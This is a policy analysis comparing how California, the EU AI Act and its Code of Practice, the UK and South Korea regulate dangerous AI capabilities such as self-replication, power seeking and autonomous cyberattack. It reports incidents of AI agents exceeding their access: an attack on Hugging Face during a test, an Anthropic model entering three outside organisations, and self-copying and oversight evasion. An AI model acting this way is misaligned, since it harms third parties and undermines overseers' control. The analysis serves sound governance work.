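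The Trump administration wants one national standard in place of these state laws. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

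The order did not cancel any state law. EPIC, a privacy organisation that has contested each federal move since then, argues that no president or agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about an order by itself, because federal law generally displaces state law only when Congress has acted. Its claim is less certain for agencies, whose regulations can override state law if Congress has given them that power.

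Congress could settle the matter but has not. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would suspend some state laws for three years. It targets state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably include much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. General laws, such as those on public nuisance, would be less likely to be suspended. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

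Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026), so both state laws stand. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible. SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53.

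### Do these laws forbid anything?

Critics see SB 53 as a disclosure law that leaves companies to police themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does not forbid any capability. As under Biden's order, a developer could disclose that its model copies itself and still release it, if the developer's own framework allowed the release.

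But the act does make a company's promises enforceable. If a large developer's framework rules out releasing a self-copying model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them would violate the act. Companies made similar promises at Seoul, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Each company still writes its own limits, though, and can change them. It has 30 days after a change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could loosen a limit, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

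*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. It argues that AI changes so fast that premature rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave society exposed. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the California report behind SB 53, so the paper isn't neutral, but it concedes that the state needs better evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. The first year supports this, since the public learned about the July attack from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. The audits that lawmakers dropped would not have started until 2030, so keeping them would not have helped in July.

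Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed that bill, now want SB 53 strengthened. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced several bills that would go further, two of which Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *RTFB*. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, delay the use of new models in that research, and potentially cap model capabilities.

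SB 27 would come much closer to prohibiting a capability than anything now in force in California, though it mainly targets AI that speeds up AI development. None of the new bills has passed. Newsweek notes that the federal draft could conflict with some of the proposed requirements, so Congress may decide how much of any new law California can enforce.

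## European Union: systemic risk in the AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for large-scale dangers and reduce those dangers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. In a survey that leaves out the United States and China, Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Unlike California's law, the Act sets no threshold of casualties or damage for this requirement.

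Replication, power seeking and autonomous cyberattack appear in the Act's preamble and in a voluntary Code of Practice, not in the articles that create these duties. Under the Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

### "High-risk" systems and "systemic risk" models

The Act's "high-risk" category covers AI systems, meaning finished products, used for sensitive purposes. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Anyone who uses a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness must first assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly note on the Act. "Systemic risk" is a separate label for general-purpose models, based mainly on what they can do.

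The terms "high-risk" and "systemic risk" are confusing because an AI system is not classed as high-risk merely for being able to copy itself, gather power or break into a hospital's network. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can do nothing else. If a company built a job-screening tool on a model capable of such hacking, the tool would be high-risk and the model would probably carry systemic risk. The two sets of duties would usually fall on different companies.

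| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the label | A product | A model that many products may share |
| Basis | Use | Capability, and sometimes reach |
| Example | Software that scores loan applicants | One of the most capable models in the world |
| Main duties fall on | Companies that supply or use the product | The model's developer |
| Duties apply from | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

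The European Commission (2025) can change both classifications without a new law. It can amend the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year, and the compute threshold for models.

The dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. The rules for these systems were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Commission proposed changes after consultations in 2025 revealed problems in putting the Act into practice. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reports the new dates and a new ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent.

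The Omnibus did not change the rules for classifying models, so for now the Act does more about dangerous capabilities than about most sensitive uses. Until December 2027, a bank can use AI to score loan applicants without meeting the high-risk requirements, but the developer of the underlying model may already have to test it for loss of control.

### How a model gets the systemic risk label

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* and the European Commission's *Article 52*, classification works like this:

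1. **Count the training compute.** The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
2. **Notify the Commission.** The developer has two weeks from the moment the model meets the condition, or from when the developer learns that it will.
3. **Contest the label, if there is a case.** The developer can submit arguments with the notification that this model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds them too weak, the label stays.
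4. **Designate other models.** The Commission can give the label to a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The count includes fine-tuning and the creation of synthetic training data. If a developer plans a 90-day training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a constant speed, the model will cross the threshold on day 30. The developer knows this from the plan, so the two weeks start much earlier. The Commission can therefore learn about a model well before anyone can test the finished version.

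According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer contesting the label has to argue from the model's capabilities. A company that used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train on poor data and ended up with a model far behind its rivals could submit the model's test results. A company with an excellent model would have a weaker case, even with excellent safeguards, because the model's capabilities remain if someone removes the safeguards.

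The criteria for designation in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the model's size, the quality or size of its training data, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

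The Annex XIII criteria don't mention replication, power seeking or hacking, although test results, autonomy and tools could all be evidence of them. The Commission could use these criteria to designate a fairly small model with unusually good hacking skills as having systemic risk, but only if the model was general-purpose. A model that could only find and exploit software flaws would be outside this part of the Act, however dangerous it was.

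Defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models also means that an older model can fall behind as the best ones improve, without becoming any safer. Kimi K3, for example, trailed the leading American models, but its testers still thought it could attack small, weakly defended companies. A fixed compute threshold avoids this problem because a model that has crossed it stays above it.

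The fixed threshold has the opposite fault of including more models as computing gets cheaper. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties. They warned that 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which only a handful of models had reached when the Act passed, might soon become unsuitable as a threshold. The Commission can raise the threshold or add capability tests, but the official text still sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>.

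### What Recital 110 adds

*Recital 110* of the AI Act lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified by the time the Act passed. They include offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and the risk that models will copy themselves or train other models. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law, help courts and officials interpret the articles but create no duties.

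The wording about training other models resembles the Beijing scientists' rule that a new system of similar ability counts as a copy. It is also very broad, because developers routinely use AI models to help train new ones. This breadth does little harm in a recital, which only identifies something to watch, but a ban with the same wording would cover routine development.

The recital does not mention power seeking by name. The nearest phrase is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which could cover a model that takes permissions nobody gave it. The recital also links systemic risk to a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the possibility of removing its guardrails. Given this text, it would be hard for a developer to claim that replication has nothing to do with systemic risk, but the recital gives no method for testing replication and no threshold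 for how much is too much.

### The Code's four risks

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more practical detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Bengio had signed the Beijing red lines the year before.

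According to a guide by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that follow the chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as dangers to public health or democratic processes.

The Code lists "self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking behaviour" among the possible causes of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It treats replication and power seeking as ways a risk could arise, much as the ministers in Seoul treated replication, and prohibits neither. A model that can copy itself may still go on sale if its developer can show that people will keep control of it.

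The Code defines cyber offence as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. Its explanation focuses on malicious people, who might use a model to carry out attacks more easily or do more damage. A single hack of a dental practice is neither large-scale nor sophisticated, but a model that let one criminal hack ten thousand practices could well qualify. The definition fits less well when an AI agent attacks without being told to, so a developer would do better to assess that case under loss of control as well.

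An appendix then lists possible sources of systemic risk, with 14 capabilities and 10 propensities.

| Category | Capabilities on the list | Propensities on the list | Risk the developer must assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its own environment | None specific | Loss of control |
| Power seeking | Evading human oversight; long-term planning | "Power-seeking"; harmful resistance to changes in its goals | Loss of control |
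| Autonomous cyberattack | Offensive cyber capabilities; operating autonomously | "Lawlessness" | Cyber offence, and loss of control if nobody ordered the attack |

"Lawlessness" means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. This test is useful for an agent that hacks a stranger's server to finish a task, because nobody has to find out what the agent intended. The Code predates the July attack on Hugging Face by a year, but another propensity on its list, "colluding" with other AI systems, describes that attack fairly well.

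The Code puts "power-seeking" in quotation marks but does not define it. A developer could take it to mean any use of unauthorised access, or only a persistent drive to gain control. The incidents of 2026 provide much more evidence of unauthorised access than of such a drive, so whether a developer reports a problem could depend on which meaning it uses.

The appendix also lists conditions outside the model, such as its access to tools and computing power and the level of human oversight. Stix and colleagues advise governments to concentrate on such conditions. These conditions are also easier to check, since an inspector can see whether an agent has a payment card without knowing how the agent would use one.

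The Code's rules on computer security contain some of its most direct measures against replication. Developers must guard against a model stealing its own weights, which the Code treats as an insider threat. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. These measures also work against dishonest employees. The requirements end once the developer publishes the weights, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

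### How a developer sets tiers and decides whether to proceed

Under the Code, a developer writes a general plan, called a framework, and then applies it to each model. The main steps are:

1. **Describe what could go wrong.** For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, such as an agent that copies itself to a customer's server.
2. **Test and estimate.** The developer evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
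3. **Set tiers.** These are measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. They are compulsory for the four risks that every developer must assess.
4. **Add a safety margin.** The margin allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that someone manages to bypass.
5. **Decide.** The developer may continue with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as holding back, restricting or recalling the model, add protections and assess the risks again.
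6. **Report.** Before release, the developer sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead.

The Code does not contain any tiers of its own. For replication, a developer might write these:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy itself on a prepared machine when told to | Normal monitoring |
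| 2 | Break into a poorly protected machine and start a copy there in at least half of attempts | Restricted internet access and close monitoring of agents |
| 3 | Pay for its own computing and keep a copy running for a month | No release until new safeguards have passed outside tests |

A model that succeeded at the break-in and copying task in 40 per cent of attempts would be in tier 1. With a safety margin of 15 percentage points, the developer would treat it as tier 2, because better software or a more patient attacker might raise its success rate by the 10 points needed to reach that tier. With a margin of 5 points, the same model could go on sale with only normal monitoring.

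Tiers suit power seeking less well, because the Code requires developers to define tiers by capability and makes propensities optional. A model that is very good at obtaining passwords can still use only those it was given, while a weaker model can take every password it finds. A sensible developer would therefore also include in its tiers how often the model exceeds its permissions in ordinary tasks.

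The testing rules are fairly strict. Evaluators must try to get the model's best performance and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. The outside investigators of the July attack had six days, although they were not assessing a model for release.

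Developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first covers developers that searched early but found no one qualified, though they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second avoids needless repetition for small updates by exempting models that are at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's process. New frontier models should rarely qualify for this exception, since they usually score higher than older ones.

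### A voluntary code and a binding duty

Article 55 of the Act (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the binding duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article does not specify in detail how to meet these duties.

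A developer can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which would carry a legal presumption of compliance for the duties it covers. The Code has less legal weight, and it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a developer had followed every step in the Code and still left a serious risk in place.

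The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatory companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Many of the others are small developers that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many frontier models the safety chapter covers. Meta refused to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either.

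A company that does not sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code. It can also expect more requests than signatories for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but would then be treated like any other non-signatory.

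Signing reduces paperwork, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies are therefore under real pressure to sign, much as they are under the American government's own "voluntary" framework. But the US administration went too far when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, since Meta refused. The EU at least publishes its terms, so a company can work out the consequences of refusing in advance.

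Researchers disagree about whether the Code changes models sold outside Europe. Christoph, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write full safety documentation only for Europe. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would be expensive. Iradukunda's argument is more convincing for tests and training than for access rules. A developer that has trained a model not to steal passwords has little reason to sell Americans a version that steals them, but it can easily give an agent more permissions in one country than in another.

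### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

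The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

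The Commission then sharpened its public statements. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in response to particular incidents.

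In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. These requests and warnings are the main enforcement steps known so far, and the Commission has not announced a fine or a recall.

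Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the July attack, so it could argue that the exclusion applies. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the compute threshold.

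OpenAI also signed the Code, which covers development and internal use. If the exclusion applied, the Commission could still ask whether OpenAI had kept its promises, but it would have much less power to punish a breach. The Anthropic case may be simpler to the extent that it involved Mythos 5, which was not purely a research model. However, the Commission would not tell journalists which versions of the models were available in the EU.

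This uncertainty matters because models may be most dangerous inside the company that builds them, where they have fewer safeguards and staff may give them a lot of computing power. California requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, and the EU could remove much of the uncertainty by adding a similar duty to the Act.

Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the July attack from a company blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the post. Since August the AI Office has also had a whistleblower tool, so an employee who sees early signs of an incident can contact the office without waiting for the company to report it.

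Its capacity to test models is another limit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect. That is a small team to check the most complicated products of the world's richest technology companies. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and in 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help with assessing systemic risks, including loss of control.

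Buying tests this way has a clear advantage over relying on evaluators that developers choose, because the contractor answers to the regulator. It would be especially useful for loss of control, where a developer has little commercial reason to search thoroughly for evidence of risk. But a contractor still needs access to the model with its safeguards off, and the AI Office needs enough experts of its own to judge the results.

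Political support may matter as much as staff. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. Their appeal suggests that they were unsure of that backing. A recall of a leading American model would be expensive for European businesses that use it, and the US government would probably object.

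### Should developers set their own limits?

The main objection to the Code is that the companies it is meant to restrain set their own risk thresholds. A developer could set its top risk tier for autonomous replication so high that no model it expects to build would reach it. It could also choose a small safety margin or an easy test. The promises firms made in Seoul had the same weakness.

The Code limits this freedom by requiring a developer to justify its tiers and keep its framework up to date with the state of the art. The developer must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has already reached, which would make an absurdly high tier easier to notice. The AI Office receives the full framework, the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a developer changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give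 the office the new version within five working days. The office can also test the model itself and reach a different conclusion.

Letting developers set thresholds first is also practical. No one has a well-tested threshold for how much replication ability is too much, and one written into law could be out of date before the first case reached court. Developers know their models best, and regulators can compare the frameworks that different developers write. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample published by METR, shows how a developer might write one around the Code's four risks.

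This defence works better for cyber offence than for loss of control. Testers can run different models on the same simulated network and compare the results, so an unusually lenient tier would stand out. Loss of control has no comparable shared measure. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* objects that governments have to act without a common, usable understanding of "loss of control", even though the term appears in the Code. A developer could therefore choose a weak measure without departing from any accepted practice.

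The AI Office could fix part of this without new legislation. The Code must be read with the office's guidance, and the office must review the Code at least every two years. The office could publish minimum tiers for the four compulsory risks and let developers set stricter ones. For replication, the minimum might be a test in which the model has to break into a machine and keep a copy of itself running there. For power seeking, it might be a limit on how often a model uses access that nobody gave it. Developers would still write most of their own frameworks, but they could not avoid a difficult decision by moving the threshold.

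## The United Kingdom, South Korea and other countries

The British government tests frontier models for hacking and self-replication, but no law lets it demand a model to test. South Korea has had a binding law on developers since January 2026, but it does not mention catastrophic dangers such as loss of control. In other countries, the most specific wording on dangerous capabilities is mostly in guidance. A survey of twenty jurisdictions found many bans on particular uses of AI, but none on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

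### Britain tests models by consent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, says in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that its purposes are to study what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, to help developers make models safer before release, and to give the government independent evidence.

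The institute chose its test domains largely by how much harm a model might do. A 2024 account of its approach says it chose to study misuse for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks because both could cause large-scale harm. It also planned to test autonomous systems, including their ability to copy themselves, as well as effects on society and the strength of developers' safeguards. These domains fit the priorities of the Bletchley Declaration, though none was specifically for power seeking.

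Schwab and colleagues list the institute's methods as capability tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), checks on safeguards, and "human uplift" tests, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. For example, one group of volunteers might attack a simulated network using the model while another group uses only a search engine. They found uplift tests in only two of the documents they surveyed, AISI's approach and the EU's Code of Practice. Uplift tests are a good measure of misuse, but they can't measure what an agent does when nobody is directing it.

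Companies choose which models to submit for all this testing. The institute has no statutory mandate, so it can't demand a model or order changes after a bad result. Early on, the Commons science committee found that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, since companies had agreed to such access at Bletchley.

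Access seems to have improved since then. In a May 2026 debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister said that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic over Mythos. But "engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to weeks of testing, and a company that cooperated this year can stop next year. Companies' consent matters less for open-weight models, which the institute can download once they are released, but a bad result then comes too late to keep the weights private.

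The UK government agreed with the science committee that AI needed its own legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put the institute on a statutory footing. By March 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark was describing legislation as an ambition (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). In July, when asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

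Regulation at the point of use suits a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator can oversee, much better than a model that breaks out of a laboratory test, because no hospital, bank or school is using that model yet and none of their regulators is responsible for it. Clark applied the approach to "most" systems, which left room for an exception for frontier models, but the promised law did not follow.

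A better argument for relying on consent is that a company may show more to a scientific partner than to an authority that can fine it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible and supports protecting it. But the report also points out that cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents, and that no action is required if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Such disagreements are the most important case, because a company has little reason to resist advice it already agrees with.

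Britain has binding rules on AI, but they deal with other problems. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 provisions on general-purpose AI in British documents, of which 12 are legally binding. Those 12 are in two laws, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

### Parliament's case for a bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee of MPs and peers was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The report's examples include sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners, and face recognition in public places. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, a year before the incidents at OpenAI and AISI.

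The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. The proposed bans include software that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). A bill along these lines would therefore mostly cover applications, like the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act, and might not mention replication or power seeking.

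The proposed law could still help with dangerous capabilities, because it would bind the companies that build models. The committee objects that large developers can pass liability on to the smaller companies that deploy their systems. Rijo reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a proposed oversight body for the whole supply chain. If due diligence included checking whether a model uses passwords that nobody gave it, the duty would cover power seeking without using the term.

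The November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addresses the three categories much more directly. The inquiry opened on 13 October with testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of four leading developers and of AISI then gave evidence. The MPs identified ten gaps in the British framework, six of which directly concern dangerous capabilities.

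| What Britain lacks | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Nobody has decided how much hacking or copying ability is too much |
| A legal right of access to models | AISI can test a closed model only if the developer agrees |
| Enough control over training, internal use and containment | The agents behind the July attack were taking a test |
| Mandatory incident reports | Other possible victims may hear of an attack too late |
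| Power to restrict or halt deployment | A bad test result has no legal effect |
| Safeguards for irreversible releases | Nobody can recall an open-weight model |

The remaining gaps concern independent checks on safety claims, evidence of safety before release, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The MPs also suggest a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would not go out of date as quickly as a list of forbidden capabilities. But until someone filled the first gap in the table, developers would have to guess what a court would consider good enough. The government doesn't have to accept any of these recommendations.

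The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers are now promising to pass, mainly concerns the organisations that attackers target. It would require providers of essential services, such as health and energy, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the break-in, but the bill's main duties would not cover the company that built the agent unless it also ran one of these services.

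Narayan's account of the summer's incidents suggests that the companies running agents need at least as much attention. Narayan concludes that existing good practice for containing and monitoring agents would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and notes that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. If both statements are right, the main failure was in how developers and testers, including AISI, ran their agents, and stricter rules for victims would not have corrected it.

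The government may still widen the bill. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in October that ministers were considering how the bill could help identify serious AI incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses would be valuable because when an agent tries to copy itself and fails, there is no victim to complain. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in their survey. The government has also committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological risks and one to build a team and tools for responding to incidents involving agents.

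### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that countries must agree that humans always retain control over AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails, which come down to this:

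- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Replication and power seeking fit under the first guardrail. Nobody can stop a copy if they don't know which machine it is running on. The first guardrail also covers an agent that attacks without being asked, while the fourth covers a hacker who uses an AI tool. The list therefore separates misuse from loss of control, much as the International AI Safety Report does.

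Burnham himself emphasized AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, a danger outside the three categories. AISI had just sent the prime minister a letter about the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

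The guardrails don't yet contain a test or a threshold. "Independent experts can check" could mean anything from an afternoon reviewing the company's own slides to a month testing the unprotected version of a model. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and the compact's practical value depends heavily on them.

The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One reason to prefer this order is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so Britain has limited influence over how they build models if it acts alone. But Britain would be asking other countries for safeguards it does not require. Two of the guardrails, on incident reports and independent checks,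 match gaps on the MPs' list.

Waiting for international agreement before legislating makes sense for limits on capability, because a country that imposed a ban alone might just get models later than its neighbours. It makes less sense for incident reports or access for AISI. Britain could require both of any company that sells to British customers without waiting for the G20 to agree on what counts as dangerous, and it would then have a working law to show other governments.

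Agreement in the G20 may also take a long time. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and tight deadlines among the obstacles. Meanwhile, attacks on Britain continue. Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled a cyberattack a few days earlier on the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's benefits ministry. The government has only now promised to review whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover its own services.

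### South Korea: a binding law with no named catastrophe

South Korea's AI Framework Act requires "AI business operators" to assess and manage risk, a term that covers both the companies that build models and those that deploy them. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the places they surveyed, only the EU and South Korea impose binding duties of this kind on developers across the whole economy.

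The Act's Enforcement Decree sets a training compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as California's, but in South Korea a model must also be state of the art and meet a test for the severity of its risks. In the EU, passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations is enough by itself to create the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

| Model | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, state of the art, severe risks | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Outside the class |
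| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far behind the best models | Presumed to have them, but the developer can contest the label | Outside the class |
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, state of the art, severe risks | Presumed to have them | Inside the class |

The Korean class is therefore very narrow. It contains no Korean models so far, because no developer based in the country had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of July 2026, according to the published compute estimates that Schwab and colleagues use. In practice, South Korea's strictest category is for foreign companies. This places little burden on Korean developers, but it makes the law's effect depend on whether American and Chinese companies comply.

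Schwab and colleagues classified the risks covered by each provision they found. The Korean Act's duties to assess risk concern critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights, financial stability and risks in general. None specifically covers a catastrophic danger such as loss of control or CBRN weapons.

A general duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was written, and an AI attack on a power station would count as a risk to critical infrastructure anyway. Replication is harder to cover, because an agent that copied itself onto idle servers and did no damage there would not obviously harm public health, finance or anyone's rights. A developer could therefore write a careful assessment under the Act without testing whether its model can copy itself. The EU's Code of Practice at least requires developers that follow it to assess loss of control.

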